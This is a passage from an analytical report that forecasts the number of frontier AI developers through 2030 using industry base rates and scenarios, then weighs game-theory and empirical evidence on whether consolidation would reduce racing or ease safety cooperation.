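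Forecasters expect a similar rate of entry. Metaculus' *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024) asks how many labs will become leaders within two years of their founding. In a later snapshot, forecasters gave a 50 percent chance to zero or one, 33 percent to two or three, and 12 percent to four or five. Taking the middle of each range gives about two labs between May 2024 and 2030, or 0.36 a year. The question leaves out older companies that move into AI, such as Meituan, so the full rate should be somewhat higher.

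FutureSearch's numbers imply faster entry than its commentary, which calls the start-ups' chances of competing "obviously low". FutureSearch counts a start-up as reaching the frontier when one of its models is in the top five on a recognised index, which is close to the strict rule. Its median dates run from April 2031 for Safe Superintelligence to June 2039 for AMI Labs, but the ranges are very wide. It gives Safe Superintelligence, which has raised about $8 billion, a 10 percent chance of reaching the frontier by November 2027. Interpolating between the published percentiles and adding up the six start-ups' chances gives about 1.7 expected arrivals by the end of 2030.

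In older industries, though, entry nearly stopped once the shakeout began. Klepper found that hundreds of firms had started making tyres in the United States in the years before 1926, but almost none did from then until 1980. The same happened in television manufacturing after 1957. An entry rate of 0.5 a year is therefore a compromise between the current high rate of entry and the near halt that usually followed in older industries.

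With h at 11 percent and e at 0.5, the formula gives 10.5 developers at the end of 2028 and 9.2 at the end of 2030. The number falls by a net 6.4 percent a year, within the range of 4 to 11 percent for past price wars.

### Why independent exits give too narrow a range

If each of 12 developers has a 60 percent chance of surviving, independent of the others, the expected number of survivors is 7.2, with a standard deviation of 1.7 and an 80 percent range of about five to nine. But developers share many risks because they raise money from the same stock markets, buy chips from the same few suppliers and depend on the same governments. Three of AI's four exits came in a single year.

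When the correlation between any two developers' fates is ρ and each survives with probability p, the variance of the number of survivors is:

N₀p(1 − p)[1 + (N₀ − 1)ρ]

With ρ at 0.2, the expression in square brackets is 3.2, and the standard deviation rises from 1.7 to about 3.0. The 80 percent range widens to between three and 11 survivors. Nobody has measured this correlation for AI, so 0.2 is an assumption. A lower value would be hard to defend, since a market crash could cut off funding for several developers within weeks. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that the dominant companies could absorb their rivals in such a crash, as happened with railroads.

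Experts' ranges are often much too narrow. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) compared analysts' forecasts for the manufacturer 3M with the results of similar companies, and found that the whole span of the forecasts would have covered only about 15 percent of the outcomes in this reference class.

### Four scenarios

A single exit rate doesn't show the main reasons why the number of developers could change, so the forecast combines four scenarios. Their probabilities are judgements, and their rates are chosen so that the averages match the base rates of about 11 percent for exit and 0.5 a year for entry.

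| Scenario | Probability | Exit rate, US / China | Entrants a year, US / China | Loose count, 2028 | Loose count, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support continues | 40% | 8% / 8% | 0.2 / 0.3 | 11.1 | 10.4 |
| Support ends or governments order mergers | 15% | 15% / 25% | 0.1 / 0.1 | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| Leaders pull away | 25% | 12% / 18% | 0.1 / 0.1 | 8.9 | 6.8 |
| Catching up stays cheap | 20% | 6% / 5% | 0.4 / 0.6 | 12.7 | 13.3 |
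| Weighted average | | 10% / 12% | 0.2 / 0.3 | 10.4 | 9.3 |

**Support continues.** Governments and investors keep funding weaker developers, and the gap to the leaders stays roughly the same. This is the most likely scenario because the funding is already under way. 第一财经 reported in July that state-backed funds were still putting large sums into AI. China's five-year plan, which runs to 2030, also makes AI-equipped robots and drones a national goal, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. Huxiu expects the leading Chinese developers to break even only between 2028 and 2030, so Chinese developers will need this support for most of the forecast period.

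**Support ends or governments order mergers.** China's government has forced steelmakers to merge and tried to reduce the number of carmakers and solar firms, usually after years of losses. AI has not reached that point, so this scenario gets only 15 percent. It includes a collapse in private funding, which could hurt American developers too. OpenAI had an operating loss of $12.3 billion in a single quarter, according to Huxiu, while Anthropic made a small adjusted profit. A voluntary merger of leading developers seems unlikely soon. *Will any two top AI labs merge by EOY 2027?*, a small prediction market on the five largest American developers, put the chance at 9 percent, with any clear takeover counting as a merger.

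**Leaders pull away.** AI-accelerated research and larger budgets let two or three developers improve faster than others can copy them. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending is quadrupling each year. Few followers could match that, so in this scenario many would keep training models but fall below half of the leading score, as Mistral did.

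**Catching up stays cheap.** Followers learn the leaders' methods within months, and newcomers such as Meituan and Reflection join the loose list. There is little direct evidence on the cost of catching up. A company that can copy the leaders should need fewer experiments and so use a larger share of its research computing for final training runs. Epoch AI found that MiniMax fits this pattern but Zhipu does not, and considers the evidence inconclusive because it has data for only three companies.

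*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) divides the future differently, by how interchangeable models become and how much they cost to build. Its "Big AI" scenario, with distinctive models and high costs, closely resembles the scenario here in which leaders pull away. Its "Generic AI" scenario, with interchangeable models and low costs, resembles the one in which catching up is cheap. Gahntz also describes a market with separate frontiers for different industries, which has no counterpart here. If developers specialised in that way, many could prosper while no longer counting as developers of general-purpose models.

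### The forecast

The calculation for the loose count combines all four scenarios. In each scenario, newcomers arrive at random, and developers share enough risk to raise the overall correlation to about 0.2 by 2030. The scenarios alone would produce a correlation of about 0.09.

Developers can move on and off the strict count several times without leaving the industry, so the forecast estimates that count by multiplying the number of developers on the loose list by the share that meet the strict standard. In July 2026, at least four of the five American developers and two of the seven Chinese ones met it. In December, three American developers and no Chinese ones did. The forecast uses the July shares if catching up stays cheap, the December shares if leaders pull away, and the average of the two otherwise. The expected strict count in 2030 is therefore 6.6 if catching up stays cheap, 2.0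 if leaders pull away, 3.9 if support continues and 2.4 if it ends.

| Median (80% range) | Now | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose, United States | 5 | 5 (3–6) | 4 (2–6) |
| Loose, China | 7 | 6 (3–8) | 5 (2–9) |
| Loose, both countries | 12 | 11 (6–14) | 9 (4–14) |
| Strict, United States | 3 | 3 (1–5) | 3 (1–5) |
| Strict, China | 0 | 0 (0–3) | 0 (0–3) |
| Strict, both countries | 3 | 4 (2–7) | 3 (1–7) |

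The medians for the two countries need not add up to the combined median. The zeros for China are also borderline, since the chance that at least one Chinese developer clears the strict bar is about 50 percent on either date. The forecast leaves out other countries, so a recovery by Mistral would add one to the loose count.

Under the loose rule, the chance that fewer than five developers will remain is 3 percent at the end of 2028 and about one in eight at the end of 2030. Under the strict rule, the chance is close to two in three on both dates.

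The count depends heavily on the definition of a frontier developer. *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* (dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred, 2023) asked forecasters on Metaculus, who estimated six. The loose list had 13 developers at that time, but six would have been a good forecast of the strict count in July 2026.

Revenue will probably stay more concentrated than the loose count suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic had nearly equal shares of a combined $105 billion in annualised revenue in August, according to Epoch AI (2026), and six leading Chinese companies together earned about a tenth as much from AI. The effective number of firms in 2030 depends on how revenue spreads from there:

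| Scenario | Assumed shares of revenue in 2030 | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support continues | 40, 30 and 15%; seven others share 15% | 2,760 | 3.6 |
| Support ends or governments order mergers | 45, 30 and 15%; two others share 10% | 3,200 | 3.1 |
| Leaders pull away | 60 and 30%; five others share 10% | 4,520 | 2.2 |
| Catching up stays cheap | 25, 20, 15 and 10%; nine others share 30% | 1,450 | 6.9 |

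The median forecast is 3.5 effective firms in 2030, with an 80 percent range of two to seven. If the market has moved halfway to its 2030 level by the end of 2028, the median for that date will be about three, with a range of two to five. The market shares behind these estimates are illustrative guesses, so the effective number is the least certain part of the forecast.

### Which inputs matter most?

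The exit rate affects the loose count for 2030 more than any other input. The table shows how the count changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed.

| Input | Low and high values | Loose count in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Exit rate | 23% and 3% a year | 5.6 and 12.5 |
| Entrants | none and one a year | 7.5 and 10.9 |
| Developers now | 10 and 15 | 8.0 and 11.1 |
| Chance that support ends | 35% and 15% | 8.3 and 9.3 |
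| Chance that leaders pull away | 45% and 25% | 8.6 and 9.3 |

AI's four exits rule out only exit rates outside the range in the table. Better data on older industries would narrow that range only slightly, because the main uncertainty is whether AI will behave like them. In the last two rows, the extra probability comes from the scenario in which support continues. A shift of 20 percentage points changes the expected count by at most one developer, so readers who disagree with the probabilities will often reach a similar central forecast.

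The strict count depends at least as much on the threshold as on anything developers do, because a threshold of 70 percent would already include at least two more developers.

### Is AI too unlike manufacturing?

AI models increasingly do AI research, so the leading developers' own products can speed up their progress. Carmakers got no such help from their cars, and no older industry shows how it affects the number of firms. This is the best reason to distrust the base rates, and why the scenario in which leaders pull away gets a probability as high as 25 percent.

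Research on forecasting suggests that people should still start from base rates. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) argues that forecasts based on similar past projects are usually more realistic than those based on the details of the case. It acknowledges that such forecasts can miss unprecedented outcomes, but argues that they should especially help with unusual projects, even though comparable cases are harder to find. In *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen and colleagues found that less than an hour of training in several techniques, including the use of comparison classes, improved the accuracy of geopolitical forecasts by 6 to 11 percent.

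None of this research tested forecasts of how many firms will survive, and it offers little help in choosing the reference class. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) warns that forecasters who choose comparisons by hand tend to pick the cases that come to mind most easily, so it favours choosing them statistically. There have been too few subsidised price wars to do that here. A blog post, *Multitudinous outside views*, argues that there is no single correct reference class, which is a reason to combine several.

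Removing the older industries would barely change the central forecast, because AI's own exit rate is so close to theirs. The objection is much stronger against the range, because if AI research becomes mostly automated before 2030, the number of developers that can keep up might fall faster than it did in any industry used here.

### Will each government keep at least one developer?

Probably, but this changes the forecast very little. Under the loose rule, the calculation gives only a 3 percent chance that China has no developer left in 2030 and a 2 percent chance that the United States has none. Ruling out both outcomes would raise the expected total by less than a tenth of a developer. Gul similarly argues that so many Chinese companies can build good models that the failure of one or two would not remove the country from the frontier.

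The objection would matter more if each government protected several developers, or if more governments protected developers at all. Chinese provinces already back local favourites, and the British government's Sovereign AI fund has invested in Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up, according to FutureSearch. But public money can keep a company open without keeping it competitive, as happened with Baichuan, and FutureSearch's median forecast is that Ineffable will reach the frontier in October 2036. A national champion could stay open for decades and still drop off both lists.

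### Do open weights outlive their makers?

Open-weight releases soften the effect of an exit on customers, because anyone who has downloaded a model can keep using it after its developer closes. If half of the Chinese developers left, their last open-weight models would still be available at roughly the cost of running them.

However, an old model does not stay close to the frontier for long, as DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash showed between October and December. Users also switch models quickly. Meta's open Llama models were once the standard choice, but Chinese models have overtaken them. *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an analysis of OpenRouter by the venture capital firm Wing, now puts Meta's share of use below 1 percent. Open weights therefore increase the number of models on sale, but the number of developers still depends on who pays for the next model.

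### Which signs should change the forecast?

The simplest test is how many of the 12 developers leave by the end of 2027. The estimated exit rate, now 11 percent a year, would fall to 9.5 percent if none leaves and rise to 12.7 percent if three do. One year's results should therefore change the central forecast only modestly, but could change the scenario probabilities much more if the exits have a common cause.

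Other signs will appear sooner:

| Sign | Scenario that becomes more likely |
|---|---|
| The best Chinese model stays above 80% of the leading score for six months (72% in December 2026) | Catching up stays cheap |
| The best Chinese model falls below 60% of the leading score | Leaders pull away |
| Meituan, Xiaomi or Thinking Machines scores above half of the leading score | Catching up stays cheap |
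| Leading developers keep their best models for internal use for longer | Leaders pull away |
| A listed developer cancels a share sale or accepts a much lower price | Support ends |
| State investors demand votes in DeepSeek, or officials propose a merger | Governments order mergers |
| State investors fund another round for a developer that private investors have turned down | Support continues |

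DeepSeek's next large model is especially worth watching, because if DeepSeek fell off the loose list despite its state money, state support would look much less effective than the forecast assumes.

Prices can also show whether weaker developers are becoming able to cover their own costs. Zhipu raised its API prices by 101 percent in the first half of 2026 while use of its models grew 40-fold, according to Huxiu. If several weaker developers can do the same and improve their margins, they will depend less on governments and investors, and the exit rate should be lower. A new round of price cuts by developers with thin margins, such as MiniMax, would suggest the opposite.

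## Would fewer developers race less?

Fewer developers would probably race less, but the drop that base rates predict, from 12 developers to about nine by 2030, is too small to make much difference. Racing pressure is the incentive to move faster or spend less on safety because a rival might get ahead. In most formal models, this pressure grows with the number of rivals, but the second and third rivals add far more than the tenth. How close the leaders are and how much they expect to gain by winning matter at least as much as the number of rivals. A price war is a separate problem because it can drain a developer's safety budget even when no rival is about to overtake it.

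### A race in which precautions cost speed

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

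A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Here e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Another number, μ, measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 5, the most capable team can be up to five points ahead of the least capable, while skipping all precautions gains a team one point.

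Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But if it wins, it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

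s = μ/(en)

If μ/(en) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which rises with the number of teams. Each extra team makes every other team less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while the benefit of reducing safety stays the same.

The results change if teams have more information. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, so stronger teams take more precautions. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, so it takes few precautions when its lead is narrow.

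These formulas give the following risks of disaster when enmity is 0.5:

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams never reduces the risk when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, or when they know everyone's. It can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. At this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two once μ exceeds about 3.8, because only weak teams then take risks and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak.

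AI developers are closest to the case in which all teams know each other's capabilities, because independent testers publish scores for new models. Unreleased models still hide part of the leaders' advantage. With μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the risk in that case is 85 percent with twelve teams, 80 percent with nine and 53 percent with three. Nobody has measured μ or enmity for AI, so only the pattern is informative. Going from twelve developers to nine barely changes the risk, and going from twelve to three still leaves most of it.

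### How much do rivals spend on a prize?

A simpler model leaves out safety and looks only at spending. In a contest of the kind that the economist Gordon Tullock analysed in 1980, n rivals compete for a prize worth V, and each rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. A rival that spends x while the others together spend y expects to earn Vx/(x + y) − x. It keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar of expected winnings, which happens when Vy/(x + y)² = 1. If all rivals are equal, y is (n − 1)x, and each spends:

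x = V(n − 1)/n²

| Rivals | Spending per rival | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25V | 0.50V |
| 3 | 0.22V | 0.67V |
| 4 | 0.19V | 0.75V |
| 9 | 0.10V | 0.89V |
| 10 | 0.09V | 0.90V |
| 12 | 0.08V | 0.92V |

Total spending rises with the number of rivals, but spending per rival falls. If the danger depends on how much risky research the whole industry does, a drop from twelve rivals to three reduces the danger by about 27 percent. A drop from twelve to nine lowers total spending by only 3 percent. If the danger depends on how fast the leading developer moves, the drop to three could make things worse, because each survivor spends almost three times as much as before.

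The size of the prize, V, matters as much as the number of rivals. Total spending falls by 44 percent when the number of rivals drops from ten to two, but an 80 percent increase in V would cancel that reduction. Consolidation could also increase V, since the winner can charge more in a market with few other sellers.

Unequal rivals also spend less. Suppose there are two, and one gets four times as much out of each dollar as the other. Each then spends 0.16V, for a total of 0.32V, compared with 0.5V if they were equal. The weaker one spends less because it has little chance of winning, so the stronger one doesn't need to spend as much to stay ahead.

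### Close rivals and the chance of catching up

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, explain in more detail how closeness matters. In their model, two firms keep improving their technology until each decides to stop for good. Better technology raises a firm's profit and market share, but advancing the frontier risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. In one of their examples, a firm stops when the proportional increase in profit from going further no longer exceeds the risk of disaster.

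With the values Fudenberg and Koh use to illustrate this example, two firms that are level may take the technology as far as 3.5 on the model's scale. A firm whose rival is stuck at the starting point stops at about 1.9. They note that their argument for the upper limit also works for more than two firms. Extending the example to four level firms raises the limit only to 4.1, so having one close rival matters more than adding two others.

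By this reasoning, the exit of StepFun or DeepSeek would barely affect the race between Anthropic and OpenAI, whose best models have similar scores. The pressure to race could fall even if no developer left, if either Anthropic or OpenAI pulled well ahead. It could rise after a merger if two trailing developers combined their chips and researchers and became a serious threat to the leaders.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares the number of developers with the value of a head start. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human experts in every scientific field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power goes to making its models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, but a lab that arrives early is more likely to lead commercially.

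A lab accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly risk of catastrophe, added up over the whole period) by at least:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. The first term grows with N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second grows with N because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from. In Gan's main example, the hurdle is 5.0 percent with two labs, 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four.

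| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, head start half as valuable | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Halving the value of a head start reduces the risk slightly more than removing one of three labs. Even with two labs, the risk is far higher than under a common rule. These figures are illustrations, not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that three labs would spend half their computing power on capability research.

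The table is also based on the assumption that the labs share a fixed amount of danger. In a variant where each extra lab adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises from one lab to five.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants raced in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

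Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but they found no difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either, but the rival's behaviour did. The odds of a player making an unsafe choice were roughly 80 percent higher if the rival had just made one. When both had just played safe, being a step ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, though this result was barely significant and depended on the method of analysis.

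The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, so the findings are weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction. Every race had only two players, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a third joins.

However, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, a weak or only moderately hostile laggard avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A laggard is dangerous when it is both capable and very hostile. A developer far below half of the leading score may therefore add less racing pressure than one a few points behind.

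### Why do later models disagree?

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, agree that having more firms is dangerous. In their model, firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms spend a larger fraction on speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda said that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it might as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

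In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which takes this logic further, the fear of coming second makes rivals race however large the catastrophe would be. But in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a large enough danger stops the race. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the danger of outrunning safety research is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can be stable, and at high levels only restraint is stable.

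The disagreement is mostly about whether one firm's restraint leads the other to hold back too. A firm that slows down while its rival presses ahead loses the race and still faces much of the danger. Slowing down can benefit the firm if the rival can see the pause and would also prefer to stop. Either outcome is possible when only two firms remain.

The number of developers may not matter much. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models how customers' choices reward safety. It suggests that the results would be roughly the same with many providers as with one, because businesses that have built their systems around one model find it hard to switch. This argument is less convincing for customers on OpenRouter, who switch easily.

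The other argument is that openness could slow the race. In Gan's model, labs slow to the pace a common rule would set if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, because nobody can then get ahead by moving faster and each lab feels the full effect of the danger it adds. Chinese open-weight releases are only partly open in this sense, since a developer can publish a model's parameters while keeping its training methods and its next model private. The leading American developers publish much less.

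### What does a price war do to safety budgets?

A developer may skip safety precautions to save time in a race or to save money in a price war. OpenAI and Anthropic race each other but have enough revenue to pay for large safety teams. MiniMax has much thinner margins and could struggle to pay for one even if it had no hope of taking the lead.

Small developers are more exposed to price cuts because much of the cost of testing a model does not depend on how many customers it has. Suppose thorough testing and safety research cost $100 million a year. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion, but 10 percent for one that earns $1 billion. If the smaller developer cuts its prices by a quarter and sells no more than before, the share rises to 13 percent. Fewer, larger developers could therefore afford more safety work for each model, though they might not do it.

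A price war might also weaken the race, since lower prices reduce the profit that a winner can expect. That effect is probably small now, because investors who cover today's losses are paying for a strong position later, and they may expect that position to be worth more once some rivals have left.

State money could relieve the pressure on safety budgets, but its effect may depend on the number of developers. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always speeds up the arrival of AGI. According to UChicago Harris, it can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they have room to invest in both speed and safety. With more firms than the critical number, the extra resources make AGI more dangerous. Nobody knows what that number is for real developers, so we can't tell from the model whether China's support for DeepSeek makes AI safer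 or more dangerous.

Devoting more computing power to safety also achieves less if the race continues. When Gan raises safety's share of every lab's computing power from 5 to 25 percent, the risk falls from 75 to 54 percent, about as much as from removing one of the three labs. The labs offset part of the benefit by using 75 percent of their computing power for capability research instead of 50 percent.

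### Banks, vehicle inspections and carmakers

Economists have long argued about whether competition makes banks take more risks. A bank with secure profits has a lot to lose by failing, so competition that reduces those profits may encourage it to take more risks. Deposit insurance could strengthen this effect, because insured depositors have less reason to leave a reckless bank. According to the economics site VoxEU, banking crises became more common after governments deregulated the industry in the late 1970s and 1980s. But a bank with little competition can charge higher interest, which may push its borrowers into riskier projects.

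The banking data do not clearly favour either side. *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (Havránek and Žigraiová, 2015) combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found little relationship between competition and stability. Results varied systematically with how researchers defined competition and stability. An average near zero could hide opposite effects in different countries, but it does not support a general rule that fewer competitors are safer.

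Vehicle inspections provide much clearer evidence. New York State licenses private garages to test car emissions, and drivers want their cars to pass. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. They compared pass rates at garages with different numbers of competitors within 0.2 miles, controlling for the neighbourhood and each car's model, age and mileage.

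Each extra competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. The average pass rate was 93 percent, so with each one a garage passed roughly one more of every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed. The first competitor had about three times the average effect, but the pass rate kept rising up to about the sixth competitor.

Garages in busy areas could differ in other ways, so competition might not have been the cause. Bennett and colleagues looked at garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and had no customers to lose. Nearby competitors did not make these garages more lenient. Competition also had almost no effect on cars built from 2001 on, for which the rules made cheating harder. Both results suggest that garages bent the rules to keep customers.

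New garages responded about four times as strongly as established ones (an increase of 0.29 percentage points per competitor, compared with 0.07). If AI is similar, newcomers trying to win customers from established developers would be the most tempted to weaken safeguards. They would also be the hardest for regulators to watch, because they have no track record.

The comparison with AI has limits. Many states fix the price of an inspection, so garages compete through leniency instead. AI developers can cut prices, which might reduce the temptation to cut corners. Drivers also benefit directly from a lenient test, while most businesses want a reliable model. Some customers, though, want a model that refuses fewer requests.

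Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes similar results for carmakers. Those facing fiercer competition cheated more on emissions, as their cars' actual emissions showed. The researchers measured competition by a carmaker's market share and by the number of similar car models available to buyers. The second measure is more like the similarity between AI models than the number of developers.

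In both cases, competition did the most damage where customers gained from a violation and outsiders bore the harm. Strict rules that are hard to evade can weaken this effect even if the number of competitors stays the same, as happened with the newer cars in New York.

### How have AI developers responded to competition?

Some developers have shortened their safety tests. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to check new models for dangerous abilities, down from months for earlier models. People familiar with the testing blamed competition. OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient. Shorter tests are not necessarily worse, but they can miss problems that take time to find.

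OpenAI also revised its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, that month. The new version allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's policy at the time contained a similar exception.

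A single careless rival can be enough to trigger such clauses, so having more developers makes a trigger more likely. Suppose each rival independently has a 10 percent chance of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards in a given year. A developer with two rivals then faces a 19 percent chance that at least one does so, and a developer with eleven rivals faces a 69 percent chance. The true difference is probably smaller, because followers reach dangerous capabilities later and some never will.

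Safety ratings do not suggest that low prices are the main cause of weak safety practices. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C in its AI Safety Index. Meta, xAI, Zhipu and DeepSeek all got a D, and Alibaba a D−. The three leaders' higher grades fit the idea that large developers can afford more safety work. But Meta is far richer than DeepSeek and got the same grade, so management priorities seem to matter more than money. The grades also depend partly on whether developers publish their policies, which does not show that their models are safe.

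Moonshot is a more direct example of a low-price developer giving up some performance for safety during a price war. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, even though this made the model less capable. According to The Next Web, the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent. Moonshot also cut its list price with this release.

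However, Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement over its previous model, which had scored 33 percent. It also published the new model's weights in November, which lets others train the missing skills back in.

### Should a country have only one project?

A government could end the race at home by merging its developers into one national project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that private companies could not protect their models from foreign spies. He also thought a secure lead over China would give the United States time to work on safety.

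Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined the idea in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024). It was very unsure whether a merger would be good overall, but tentatively guessed that it would be bad. A single project would end the race between American companies but might make China race harder. Forethought's main worry was that it would concentrate too much power.

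*Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports the international objection by arguing that racing makes a country's opponents more likely to race too. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns that rivals might respond to an American Manhattan Project for AI with sabotage.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, greater hostility can cancel the benefit of having fewer teams. With μ at 1 and everyone's capability known, the risk of disaster is 67 percent both for five teams with an enmity of 0.5 and for two teams with an enmity of 1. Merging developers into national projects might therefore not reduce the risk if it turned a commercial contest into a military one. The case for a merger is stronger if the two governments already see AI as a military contest, because enmity would then have less room to rise.

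A single project would concentrate power, which would be a problem even if it made accidents less likely. Whoever controlled it could use the most capable AI before anyone else had a comparable system, and customers, researchers and courts would have few alternatives if its leaders abused their position. Several companies can check one another by hiring away unhappy staff, testing one another's models and offering customers a choice. These checks weaken gradually as developers leave, but a merger into one project would remove them all at once.

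Vipra and Korinek found arguments on both sides. A dominant developer may take safety more seriously because it has less need to rush. But if the whole economy relies on one model, a single flaw can cause failures everywhere, and a dominant company can gain too much influence over its regulators. In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) add that the hope of dominating the market already gives developers a reason to understate risks. Several of them work for Martian, which has a commercial interest in the alternative they propose, a system that sends each request to the most suitable of many models. Their argument is also about competing to become dominant, so it is little help in predicting how a developer would behave once it had won.

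A government could add a public project alongside the private developers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a government project that puts safety before speed can reduce the overall risk, partly because private competitors respond by becoming more cautious. This would work only if the government kept the project cautious even when a foreign rival seemed about to overtake it.

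## Would fewer developers find it easier to agree on safety?

Fewer developers would probably find it easier to agree, formally or tacitly, on safety precautions that none of them would take alone. Most of the benefit comes when only two or three developers matter, so going from 12 to nine would help very little. Agreements also face other obstacles. Developers can hide a broken safety promise more easily than a price cut, competition law makes some agreements risky, and the leaders cannot slow down for long while developers outside the agreement catch up.

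### When does cooperation last?

Economists usually study cooperation among rivals as a repeated game. Suppose n equal firms earn a total of M each round if they all cooperate, so each gets M/n. A firm that cheats takes the whole M once, but the others then stop cooperating for good, and nobody earns anything in later rounds.

Each firm values a dollar in the next round at δ dollars today, where δ is between 0 and 1. Cooperating forever is worth M/n + δM/n + δ²M/n and so on, which adds up to (M/n)/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth M. Cooperation therefore lasts if:

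(M/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ M, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

To keep cooperating, two firms must each give the future a weight of at least 0.5, while five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9. Each extra firm reduces what the others earn by cooperating, but not what they could gain by cheating. A fall from 12 developers to nine lowers the required weight only from 0.92 to 0.89, while a fall to three lowers it to 0.67.

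The weight also depends on how long a round lasts, which is the time rivals need to discover cheating and respond. Suppose a developer values a dollar next year at 80 cents today. If rivals take a year to notice and respond, the weight is 0.8 and up to five developers can cooperate. If they take two years, the weight is 0.64 and only two can. If they take a month, it is 0.98 and more than 50 can. Faster detection could therefore help cooperation more than a series of mergers.

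### What makes cooperation harder?

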